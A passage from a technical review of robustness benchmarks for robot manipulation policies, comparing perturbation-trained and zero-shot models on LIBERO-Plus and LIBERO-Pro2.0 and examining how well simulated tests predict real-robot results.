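| Factor | Trajectories collected | OpenVLA-OFT_m | OpenVLA-OFT+ | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
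| Camera | 4,000 | 55.6 | 92.8 | 84% |
| Noise | 4,000 | 78.6 | 89.3 | 50% |
| Background | 4,000 | 91.0 | 93.9 | 32% |
| Lighting | 4,000 | 92.7 | 94.9 | 30% |
| Layout | 2,400 (extra objects only) | 68.7 | 77.6 | 28% |
| Language | 4,000 | 81.0 | 85.8 | 25% |
| Robot start | 0 | 21.7 | 30.3 | 11% |
| All tasks | 22,400 | 67.9 | 79.5 | 36% |

The results mostly support the narrower view. The camera factor alone accounts for about half of the total gain. Training removes a smaller share of the failures caused by the starting pose than of those caused by any other factor, and the starting pose causes more than half of the failures that remain.

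The starting-pose score rose by 8.6 points without any relevant examples, but this may not reflect general robustness. The ordinary OpenVLA-OFT, with separate weights for each suite, already scored 31.9% on this factor, slightly more than OpenVLA-OFT+, so the extra training may only have restored something the baseline lacked. Fei and colleagues report no control trained for another 100,000 steps on clean demonstrations, so the effect of the perturbed data can't be separated from the effect of longer training. The 37-point camera gain is far too large to come from extra steps alone, but the missing control could matter for the smaller gains.

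The layout factor could provide a second natural experiment, because the training set has extra objects but no moved targets. The published layout score of 77.6% combines both kinds of change. Separate scores would show whether training with extra objects also helps a policy when the target has moved.

### The same training set with other models

In *Libra-VLA*, Wei, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained three more models on the LIBERO-Plus set. Their own model, also called Libra-VLA, chooses a movement in two stages. A planner picks one of ten coarse values for each dimension of the movement, and a second network uses the images and these values to generate the precise movement. The model has no large-scale pretraining on robot data.

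Libra-VLA scored 79.5% on LIBERO-Plus after training only on clean demonstrations, the same total as OpenVLA-OFT+. The table shows how the two models' component scores differ, and gives Libra-VLA's results after Wei and colleagues also trained it on the perturbed set.

| Factor | OpenVLA-OFT+ (perturbation-trained) | Libra-VLA (zero-shot) | Libra-VLA (perturbation-trained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 92.8 | 68.9 | 94.5 |
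| Robot start | 30.3 | 48.8 | 41.8 |
| Language | 85.8 | 92.7 | 83.2 |
| Lighting | 94.9 | 97.9 | 95.3 |
| Background | 93.9 | 93.4 | 94.3 |
| Noise | 89.3 | 86.3 | 93.7 |
| Layout | 77.6 | 77.5 | 75.3 |
| Total | 79.5 | 79.5 | 82.3 |

OpenVLA-OFT+, which was trained with moved cameras, does far better than Libra-VLA when the camera is moved. Libra-VLA does far better from a new starting pose, which neither model was trained on. The total scores alone would suggest that the two models are equally robust.

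Perturbed training raised Libra-VLA's camera score by 25.6 points but lowered its scores on four other factors. The starting-pose score fell by 7.0 points, perhaps because thousands of extra demonstrations that all begin from the usual pose made the model more dependent on it. That explanation doesn't fit OpenVLA-OFT_m, whose starting-pose score rose after similar training. The 9.5-point drop on reworded instructions is even harder to explain, because the training set includes 4,000 trajectories with rewritten instructions. Both drops come from a single training run, so we can't tell whether either would happen again.

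The reported total of 82.3% also looks slightly too high. Weighting the seven factor scores by the number of tasks gives 81.6%, so the net gain was probably about 2 points. The same calculation reproduces the totals for the other models that Wei and colleagues trained.

Those models, π0 and π0.5, reached 67.4% and 75.7% after training on the perturbed set. They again scored lowest on the starting pose, at 21.1% and 41.7%. All four perturbation-trained models score at least 28 points lower on this factor than on their next-lowest.

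π0.5 scored 75.7% after training on perturbed data, but that score doesn't show whether the training helped or harmed it. *ΔWAM* lists the same model at 85.7% without any perturbed training, but the two teams fine-tuned π0.5 separately, and Wei and colleagues don't report a zero-shot score for their own version. The effect on π0 is also unclear, because its 67.4% falls between its two published zero-shot totals. The effect of perturbed training is clear only when the same team tests the same model before and after.

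### How LIBERO-Plus scores rose

When Fei and colleagues released LIBERO-Plus in October 2025, their best zero-shot score was 69.6%, and training on perturbed data raised the best score to 79.5%. During 2026, several models scored above 79.5% without training on the benchmark's kinds of perturbation. The table lists some of the scores in percent, along with scores for the two factors that have been difficult for most models.

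| Model | Trained on perturbed tasks | Total | Camera | Robot start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | No | 69.6 | 56.4 | 31.9 |
| Libra-VLA | No | 79.5 | 68.9 | 48.8 |
| π0.5 | No | 85.7 | 72.0 | 76.6 |
| ΔWAM | No | 87.8 (82.8 from its factor scores) | 60.9 | 96.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT+ | Yes | 79.5 | 92.8 | 30.3 |
| Libra-VLA | Yes | 82.3 (81.6 from its factor scores) | 94.5 | 41.8 |

The π0.5 row combines figures from two papers, *ΔWAM* for the total and *Geometric Action Model for Robot Policy Learning* for the two factors.

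ZERITH V2.5 has the highest total, 93.7%, but this figure comes from its developer and still needs independent confirmation. π0.5's 85.7% is the highest zero-shot total in the table that is consistent with the model's factor scores.

Zero-shot and perturbation-trained models have different weaknesses. The zero-shot models π0.5 and ΔWAM still fail in more than a quarter of episodes when the camera moves. The perturbation-trained models rarely fail under camera changes, but they fail in most episodes when the arm starts in a new pose. Wei and colleagues were right to list the two groups separately, because a combined leaderboard would hide this difference.

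### Transfer to a different suite

A stricter test is to run a model trained for one benchmark on another. *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, which perturbs tasks both before and during an episode, tests 17 policies, including OpenVLA-OFT+, which it confirms is the version trained on LIBERO-Plus data. The table gives success rates in percent. The camera rows are averages over the four task suites, calculated from the published results.

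| Test | OpenVLA-OFT_m | OpenVLA-OFT+ |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus, total | 67.9 | 79.5 |
| LIBERO-Pro2.0, clean | 92.5 | 92.1 |
| LIBERO-Pro2.0, changes before the episode | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| LIBERO-Pro2.0, changes during the episode | 64.3 | 63.8 |
| LIBERO-Pro2.0, camera change before the episode | 13.8 | 9.6 |
| LIBERO-Pro2.0, camera change during the episode | 50.4 | 45.0 |

OpenVLA-OFT+'s 11.6-point gain on LIBERO-Plus disappears on LIBERO-Pro2.0. Some of this is expected, because LIBERO-Pro2.0 includes perturbations the model wasn't trained on, such as a change to command timing that causes nearly every policy to fail. More surprisingly, the model does no better with changed cameras, where it had improved most.

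The wrist camera may explain this. When LIBERO-Pro2.0 changes the camera before the episode, OpenVLA-OFT_w, which has no wrist camera, succeeds in 65.0% of episodes, compared with 15.4% for the ordinary OpenVLA-OFT. In LIBERO-Plus, which moves only the third-person camera, OpenVLA-OFT_w succeeds in 10.4% and OpenVLA-OFT in 56.4%. The LIBERO-Pro2.0 camera test therefore probably disturbs the wrist view, and perhaps the third-person view too. If so, OpenVLA-OFT+ learned to cope with a displaced third-person camera but not with camera displacement in general.

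One large improvement doesn't show in the averages because small losses elsewhere cancel it out. When the receiving object starts in a new place in the Object suite, success rises from 6.7% for OpenVLA-OFT_m to 63.3% for OpenVLA-OFT+. The reason is unclear, since the LIBERO-Plus training set doesn't move the receiving object either.

The comparison covers only eight tasks and one set of weights for each model. It is still good evidence that a higher LIBERO-Plus score after training on LIBERO-Plus data needn't mean a higher score on other perturbations.

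### Known perturbations in other tasks

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* also reports the opposite test, in which the policy has trained on the perturbations but not on the test tasks with those perturbations applied. The team fine-tuned π0.5 on perturbed versions of eight tasks, with ten trajectories per task, and tested it on perturbed versions of eight others. π0.5 had already learned the clean versions of the test tasks, so only the combination of task and perturbation was new. Each row of the table averages the results for a change made before the episode and a similar change made during it.

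| Perturbation | π0.5 before | π0.5 after | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target in a new pose | 61.9 | 68.8 | 6.9 |
| Receiving object in a new pose | 71.0 | 73.2 | 2.1 |
| Obstacle on the path | 19.8 | 96.3 | 76.5 |
| Camera calibration | 8.1 | 20.8 | 12.7 |
| Robot state | 78.7 | 91.7 | 12.9 |
| Average | 47.9 | 70.1 | 22.2 |

Most of the average gain of 22.2 points comes from obstacles. Without that row, the average gain is 8.7 points. The policy evidently learned something about obstacles from very few demonstrations and could use it in other tasks. The success rate doesn't show whether it learned to look for a free path or learned one standard detour that happens to work in most of the test scenes.

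Camera changes remain difficult, with a score of 20.8%. Avoiding an obstacle may require only one new behavior, but moving the camera changes how every point in the image corresponds to the places the arm can reach. Training on a handful of views may not be enough to learn this. OpenVLA-OFT+ trained on thousands of demonstrations with varied camera views and reached 92.8% on the camera changes in LIBERO-Plus, but the test views were close to those in training and the tasks were the same.

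### When the benchmark becomes a target

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. LIBERO-Plus was meant to test how policies handle changes they weren't trained on. Once developers want to advertise a high score, they have a reason to train for its seven factors in particular. A team that finds its model weak on camera changes and adds more camera views to the training data is doing sensible engineering, but its score then becomes a worse guide to how the model would handle a change that nobody thought to include.

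One sign of this is that a model improves only on the factors it was trained on. OpenVLA-OFT+ mostly fits this, and Libra-VLA partly does, since it improved most on camera changes but got worse on instruction changes despite training on them. Another sign is that the gain disappears on a different suite, as it did for OpenVLA-OFT+ on LIBERO-Pro2.0. Both signs show that the benchmark's score now measures something narrower, but neither proves that anyone deliberately targeted the benchmark.

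A third sign, harder to detect from outside, is that a team tried many designs and kept the one that scored best on the test. This can fit a model to the test even when the test scenes are kept out of training. Suppose a team trains ten equally good versions of a model, and chance differences between training runs have a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the ten will score about 3 points above the true level on average, and that gain would not carry over to a new test. The effect grows with the number of versions tried, and papers rarely report the full number.

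Wei and colleagues report such choices unusually clearly. They compared 2, 10, 50 and 100 coarse values per dimension, three ways of training the second network and four planning intervals, all on standard LIBERO. Their 97.2% score there is the best result in each comparison, so it may be slightly inflated. Their zero-shot LIBERO-Plus score is less likely to be inflated in this way, because they did not report using that benchmark to make the choices.

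Keeping some tasks for testing only, as LIBERO-Pro2.0 does, reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. LIBERO-Pro2.0 also provides 39,390 training trajectories for the other 32 tasks, with the same kinds of perturbation as in the test. Future policies can therefore be trained on every kind of perturbation in the test. Their scores will measure whether that training transfers to the test tasks, but not how the policies would handle other kinds of perturbation.

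### The case for varied training

Training on perturbed data is still legitimate, and it is one of the oldest and most dependable ways to make a policy robust. In Factor World, for example, it worked well even with textures that the policies had never seen. If a factory's cameras get knocked by up to 30 degrees, its engineers should train with cameras displaced by up to 30 degrees, and a score of 92.8% under those conditions would be what they need to know.

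The distinction between zero-shot and perturbation-trained models is also somewhat blurry. A model pretrained on 10,000 hours of robot data has seen many camera positions too, though in other tasks. It counts as zero-shot on LIBERO-Plus because its demonstrations of the 40 test tasks were unperturbed. If the only aim were a robot that works, it would be rather arbitrary to accept varied views in pretraining but object to them in fine-tuning.

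The disagreement is about what the score should be used for. A score from a policy trained on perturbed data is a fair measure of performance under the listed conditions, and probably a more useful one than a zero-shot score. It is much weaker evidence that the policy has learned to find a bowl from any camera position, because the policy may have learned a large but limited set of views.

Better splits between training and test data could serve both purposes. A team could train on six of the LIBERO-Plus factors, test on the seventh, and repeat this for each factor. It could also train with cameras moved by up to 30 degrees and test at 60, to check whether the policy works beyond the views it was trained on. The starting poses missing from Fei and colleagues' training set accidentally created one such test, and the result was poor.

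More varied data of the right kind might still fix that weakness. Replayed recordings are easy to produce, but they only teach a policy when to keep its movement the same. For examples in which the movement has to change, a planner, a person or a capable policy must produce a new trajectory. The demonstrations that Chen and colleagues added for π0.5 were of this kind. They raised success with swapped positions by less than OpenVLA-OFT+ gained on camera changes, but a policy can't pass the swapped-position test by repeating its old movements.

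## Paired tests in simulation and on real robots

A simulated perturbation test is useful for real robots only if the same changes harm performance similarly on them. Several teams have checked this by running matching tests in simulation and on real robots. Their results are easy to misread because the two can agree in one respect and disagree in another.

### Three kinds of agreement

Simulated and real results can agree in success rate, so a policy that succeeds in 60% of simulated episodes also succeeds in about 60% of real ones. They can agree in how the factors rank, so if moving the camera lowers success more than changing the lighting in simulation, it also does on the robot. Or they can agree in how the policies rank, so the policy with the best simulated score is also the best on the robot.

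A company deciding whether its robot is ready needs accurate success rates, a team planning its next demonstrations needs to know which factors do the most harm, and someone choosing between policies needs to have them ranked correctly. A simulator that scores every policy 15 points too low would mislead the company about its robot's readiness but still rank the policies correctly. Yang, Eppner and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, therefore propose separate measures for gaps in success rates and for violations of rank order. They also suggest comparing the robot's motions, since equal success rates can hide quite different behaviour.

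Papers often report R² instead, which is the square of the correlation r. It measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (exactly). The table below shows invented success rates, in percent, for one policy attempting three tasks with a moved camera and with new lighting.

| Invented test | Task A | Task B | Task C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved camera, simulated | 80 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
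| Moved camera, real | 60 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| New lighting, simulated | 60 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| New lighting, real | 75 | 55 | 35 | 55 |

The real rates are always 20 points below the simulated ones for the camera and 15 points above them for lighting, so R² is exactly 1 for each factor. Yet lighting does more harm than the camera in simulation but far less on the robot. R² is high only because task A is easier than task C both in simulation and on the robot. Pooling all six pairs of numbers gives an R² of 0.51, and the simulated order of the factors is still wrong.

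### The Colosseum's test with 3D-printed objects

Pumacay and colleagues recreated four Colosseum tasks in the real world with 3D-printed objects: fitting a square piece onto a pole, sliding a block to a target, scooping up a cube with a spatula and placing a chess piece. They trained one PerAct model on five real demonstrations per task and another in simulation. They then tested each model in the environment it was trained in, with ten episodes per test in each of three runs.

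The two success rates differed by 6.67 points without perturbations and by less than 5 points for five factors, including lighting, distractors and table texture.

Pumacay and colleagues also calculated an R² for each factor, using each run of each task as a data point, and report a mean of 0.614. Seven factors have values between 0.74 and 0.94, with table colour the highest, and three (target colour, table texture and camera pose) have values between 0.46 and 0.52. They don't give values for the remaining factors, which must average less than 0.45 if 0.614 is an unweighted mean.

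This is the calculation from the invented example, so a high value mainly shows that the same tasks were easy in simulation and on real robots. It doesn't test whether simulation ranks the factors correctly. Average success rates can also nearly match without a high R², as they did for table texture, where R² was only about 0.5.

On the real robot, recolouring the target lowered success by 82.6%, and resizing it raised success by 4.34%. These figures are very close to 19/23 and 1/23, so the number of successes without perturbation was probably 23 or a multiple of 23. In that case, the improvement from resizing is between one and five episodes out of 120, which could be chance, but the loss from recolouring is much too large for that. Target colour was also among the most damaging factors in the simulated benchmark, though PerAct lost only about 30% of its successes there, on a wider set of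 tasks.

Another experiment compared combinations of The Colosseum's perturbations with everyday scenes that have the same features, such as a cluttered workbench. PerAct had to slide a block to a target, in five trials of ten episodes for each scene. It had trained on real demonstrations, so the perturbation combinations and the everyday scenes were probably both tested on the real robot.

| Combination | Success with Colosseum perturbations | Success in everyday scene | Reported R² |
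|---|---|---|---|
| Distractors and target size | 24% | 12% | 0.75 |
| Distractors and lighting | 64% | 46% | 0.01 |
| Lighting, table texture, distractors and target size | 36% | 20% | 0.83 |

Pumacay and colleagues describe squared correlations of 0.75 and 0.83 as strong, but their trial results show that the correlations themselves are negative, at about −0.87 and −0.91. Positive correlations wouldn't have meant much either, since trial 1 in one scene has no particular connection to trial 1 in the other. The averages, which are better evidence, rank the three combinations in the same order in both kinds of scene, with success 12 to 18 points lower in the everyday scenes.

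### Colosseum V2's test with one ACT policy

Morgan and colleagues reproduced five one-arm tasks from Colosseum V2, including lifting a cube and taking a dish from a rack. They trained one ACT policy on 60 demonstrations per task and ran 20 trials of each task under each of seven conditions. The conditions were no perturbation, a missing instruction, a resized target, and a new colour for the target, background, table or light.

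Over the 35 pairs, R² is 0.49, and the best-fitting line is

S_sim = 0.86 · S_real + 15.1

where S_sim and S_real are the simulated and real success rates in percent. A policy that succeeds in 50% of real trials would score about 58% in simulation, so the simulated scores are generally too high.

Users of the benchmark need to predict in the other direction, from simulation to the robot. If this is an ordinary least-squares fit, the slopes in the two directions multiply to R², so the reverse slope is 0.49 / 0.86, or about 0.57. A fall of 20 points in simulation then goes with an average fall of about 11 points on the robot. The small number of real trials causes some of this weakening, since a rate from 20 trials has a margin of error of up to ±22 points.

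Simulation and hardware agree better when each success rate is divided by the success rate in the clean condition. The mean difference in this relative robustness is 12.3 points, and Morgan and colleagues conclude that simulation preserves the relative effects of perturbations well. That conclusion is fair for large effects, but two factors whose effects differ by less than 12 points could easily rank in a different order in simulation than on hardware. The average may also include the clean condition, where the difference is zero by definition. If it does, the other six conditions differ by 14.4 points on average. One of those six is the missing instruction, an easy case because ACT mostly ignores instructions in simulation.

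The hardware test also leaves out moved cameras and randomized starting poses. Randomized poses caused most of the performance loss under the "action" perturbations in Colosseum V2, so the benchmark's most troublesome factors still need to be tested on real robots.

Neither Colosseum study can show whether simulation ranks policies correctly, because each tested only one kind of policy on a real robot. For example, simulation might show that moving the camera barely affects PerAct but severely reduces π0.5's performance. A real-robot test of PerAct alone could match the simulated result exactly without showing whether π0.5's performance would also drop on a real robot. Morgan and colleagues list testing only one policy as a limitation.

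### Which factors do the most harm on real robots

Three other studies perturbed real scenes one factor at a time. Their rankings of the factors can be compared with those from simulation, although the studies don't pair each real perturbation with a simulated one.

In the Factor World paper, Xie and colleagues tested a mobile robot that picked up six kinds of objects from a cabinet top. The robot's policy used RT-1, a transformer architecture for robot control, and was trained on more than 115,000 human-collected demonstrations.

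*Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained OpenVLA-OFT entirely in simulation and tested it on a real two-armed robot in more than 10,000 trials. For each of five tasks, the study trained ten versions with different kinds of variation in the simulated demonstrations. The table uses the version trained with every kind of variation, because the version trained on clean scenes succeeded in only 14 of 120 trials even without a perturbation.

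In *ROBOSNAP*, Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2026) present a system that builds a simulated scene from a single photograph. They tested robustness by applying six perturbations to real scenes. The table gives their results for π0.5 fine-tuned on 30 real demonstrations for each of ten tasks. All figures are success rates in percent, and those for Jin and colleagues are totals over their published trial counts.

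| Condition | Xie and colleagues (RT-1) | Jin and colleagues (OpenVLA-OFT) | Zhang and colleagues (π0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.7 | 50.8 | 32.7 |
| Lighting | 83.3 | 44.7 | 26.3 |
| Distractors | 80.6 | 25.3 | 29.0 |
| Background behind the table | 88.9 | – | – |
| Table texture | 52.8 | 37.8 | 25.7 |
| Unfamiliar objects included | – | 41.4 | – |
| Target moved | – | – | 16.7 |
| Camera moved | 45.8 | – | 13.3 |
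| New starting pose | – | – | 5.7 |

Moving the camera hurt performance most in Xie and colleagues' real tests and second most in RoboSnap, after a new starting pose. Changes to the camera and starting pose also caused the largest average losses for VLAs in LIBERO-Plus. The real tests and LIBERO-Plus used different tasks, cameras and training data, so these weaknesses are less likely to be an artefact of one simulator. Lighting changes had a fairly mild effect in all three real studies, removing between 9% and 20% of successes.

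The studies disagree most about distractors. Distractors halved the success rate in Jin and colleagues' tests, where they were the most harmful of four changes. In RoboSnap, they were the least harmful of six. The scenes differed in how crowded they were, since Jin and colleagues added up to eight objects and RoboSnap added some cubes and fruit.

The policies' training also differed. When Jin and colleagues varied only distractors in training, success with real distractors rose to 32 of 360 trials, from 14 of 360 with clean training. After training with distractors, distractors did no more harm than lighting. As in the comparison between Factor World and The Colosseum, the ranking of factors by harm depends on what varied in training.

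Small differences within each column may not be reliable. The real-robot percentages that Xie and colleagues report are consistent with 32 successes in 36 trials for backgrounds, 20 in 24 for lighting and 29 in 36 for distractors, which are too close to rank. In simulation, backgrounds were harder than the other two. Xie and colleagues suggest that the real policy handled backgrounds well because its demonstrations contained many of them, but the reversal could also be due to chance. Table textures and camera changes caused much larger losses both in simulation and on the real robot.

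In the real-robot tests, as in most of Factor World's simulated pairs, combining two factors was about as hard as the harder factor alone. Success was 52.8% with a new table texture alone, 50.0% when distractors were added, and 55.6% when a new background was added instead.

RoboSnap offers another kind of evidence that simulated perturbations resemble real ones. Zhang and colleagues added generated demonstrations to π0.5's training, half of them with the six perturbations applied in simulation. Success on the real robot rose from 13.3% to 31.7% with a moved camera and from 5.7% to 23.3% with a new starting pose. Without perturbations, it rose less, from 32.7% to 41.7%. The gain with a moved camera would probably have been smaller if the simulated camera changes had little in common with real ones.

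### Whether simulation ranks policies correctly

Testing the order of policies requires several policies in both places. A common measure is the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, which RoboSnap takes from SIMPLER, an earlier project that evaluated real-robot policies in simulated scenes. For N policies with real success rates R_i and simulated rates S_i, it is

MMRV = (1/N) · Σ_i max_j |R_i − R_j| · 1[simulation and reality disagree about the order of i and j]

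The last term is 1 if simulation and the real tests rank the two policies in different orders, and 0 otherwise. Suppose three policies have real success rates of 60%, 50% and 20%, and simulation swaps the best two. Those two each have a maximum violation of 10 points and the third has none, so the MMRV is 20/3, or 6.7 points. Swapping two policies with nearly equal real success rates therefore adds little to the MMRV.

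The same formula can compare tasks instead of policies. RoboSnap reports an MMRV of 0.0066 and a correlation of 0.887 for π0.5 over ten tasks without perturbations, so the tasks that were difficult for π0.5 in simulation were mostly difficult on the robot too. The correlation for π0 was 0.849. These figures don't show whether the policy that does better in simulation, π0 or π0.5, would also do better on the robot.

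Several evaluations compare policies, often using results from RoboArena, which tests general-purpose policies on real robots. RoboLab, by Yang and colleagues, ranked four policies in the same order as RoboArena. The correlation between the scores was only 0.68, partly because RoboArena uses Elo ratings, as in chess, instead of success rates. A random order would have a 1 in 24 chance of matching, so the match is useful but limited evidence.

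*MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 and a rank correlation of 0.98 between its simulated results and 752 real picking tests from RoboArena. The correlations for opening and closing things were also positive, but less certain because there were fewer real episodes. *RoboWorld* (2026) replaces the physics simulator with a neural network that generates the camera images after each action. Its scores for eight policies had a correlation of 0.989 and a rank correlation of 0.970 with RoboArena's, and agreement improved with more trials.

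Other teams copied the real scene more closely. *DREAM* (2026) ran the same weights of three policies in a reconstructed scene and on the robot, with matching object positions. In two tasks, simulated success was mostly 7 to 14 points lower than real success, but the comparison between policies held. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) used 20 matched starting positions for each of four tasks and also found strong positive correlations, but scores were slightly higher in its learned simulator than on the robot. Evidently, no single correction turns simulated success rates into real ones.

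Most of these results concern performance on ordinary tasks. A simulator could rank policies correctly on those tasks and still be wrong about which one copes best with a moved camera. Two studies come closer to perturbation testing. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) compared four versions of one policy in 250 real runs and 5,000 simulated episodes with varied textures, varied objects and four distractors. The person running the robot didn't know the simulated results. The simulated and real results appeared to agree closely, though the paper describes the real tests as limited.

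In the larger comparison, Jin and colleagues tested all ten versions of OpenVLA-OFT under unfamiliar conditions in simulation and in the real world. Averaged over the five tasks, the versions rank in the same order in both settings, from clean training (19.4% simulated, 7.2% real) to training with all five kinds of variation (52.8% and 37.8%). For every version, the simulated average is 11 to 15 points higher than the real one.

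In the detailed real-robot results, three rows for the bell-clicking task contradict the main table, but they are identical to rows for another task and look like a copying error. If they were correct, the order would no longer match exactly.

The steady gap of 11 to 15 points didn't hold for a different training method. When Jin and colleagues trained a clean version further with reinforcement learning in the simulator, it averaged 53.4% in simulation and 33.4% on the robot, a gap of 20 points. It scored almost the same in simulation as the version trained with all five kinds of variation, but 4.4 points lower on the robot. When they varied the scenes during reinforcement learning, the gap grew to 28 points (70.8% and 42.8%). Training in a simulator may teach a policy behaviours that work only there, so ranking different kinds of policy is a harder test of the simulator than ranking ten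 versions trained in the same way.

The conditions in this study were also only loosely matched. The simulated tests changed the table height and camera position, for example, while the real ones introduced unfamiliar objects. A full test would run several policies, each with its weights unchanged, in simulation and on real robots under the same perturbations. Testing five policies on ten tasks under six factors, with 20 trials for each combination, would take 6,000 real trials, which is fewer than Jin and colleagues ran.

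### Why simulated and real results differ

Rendering is one cause, because a simulator can change the colour of a light without changing anything else, while a coloured spotlight in a real room also creates new shadows and reflections. Pumacay and colleagues noticed that coloured light could greatly alter an object's appearance in the real-robot tests. Depth cameras raise a similar problem for PerAct, because simulated depth readings are usually exact and real ones contain errors.

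Jin and colleagues trained policies on images rendered at different quality levels. Success on real robots improved when they switched on ray tracing, which calculates the paths of light through the scene, but higher settings added little. They also distorted the physics, reducing friction from 0.5 to 0.001 and gravity from 9.81 to 0.05 m/s². Restoring realistic physics helped less than improving the images. However, the experiment changed the training data, and inaccurate physics might matter more when the simulator is used for testing.

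Inaccurate contact physics is another cause, and it affects some tasks much more than others. In Jin and colleagues' study, the version trained with every kind of variation stacked bowls in 65% of simulated episodes and 63.1% of real ones, but with a hammer and a block it succeeded in 49% of simulated episodes and only 11.5% of real ones. Gripping and swinging a tool depend heavily on friction and on how the arm responds, which may explain part of the gap. Appearance matters too, since none of the ten versions succeeded with the real hammer in 60 trials with distractors.

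RoboSnap estimates friction and mass with a vision-language model rather than measuring them. π0.5 closed a laptop in 73.3% of simulated episodes and 50.0% of real ones.

Too few trials can also make simulated and real results appear to disagree. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) reconstructed scenes with rope and soft toys. Its confidence intervals were wide when it simulated one episode for each real starting position. Simulating 200 random starting positions narrowed them and made the correlations more stable. However, more simulated episodes can't remove the error in the real success rates.

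A mismatch in the size of the perturbations probably affects the order of factors most. The Colosseum draws from 20 colours in simulation but used only two new colours for its real target objects. If those two were unusually hard for PerAct, the real loss of 82.6% would be too high, and repeating the test with the same two colours wouldn't correct it. In RoboSnap, "lighting" means switching off the room light, and "camera" means one new viewpoint. With a smaller camera movement, "camera" could have ranked below "lighting".

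Some factors are easy to match because they can be measured physically. A camera, for example, can be moved 10 centimetres both in simulation and in the real setup. Appearance is harder to match, but Xie and colleagues compared two factors on the real robot simply by using the same patterned papers to cover the table and the wall behind it. Success fell to 52.8% with the papers on the table but only to 88.9% with them on the wall, so the difference can't come from one pattern being stranger than the other.
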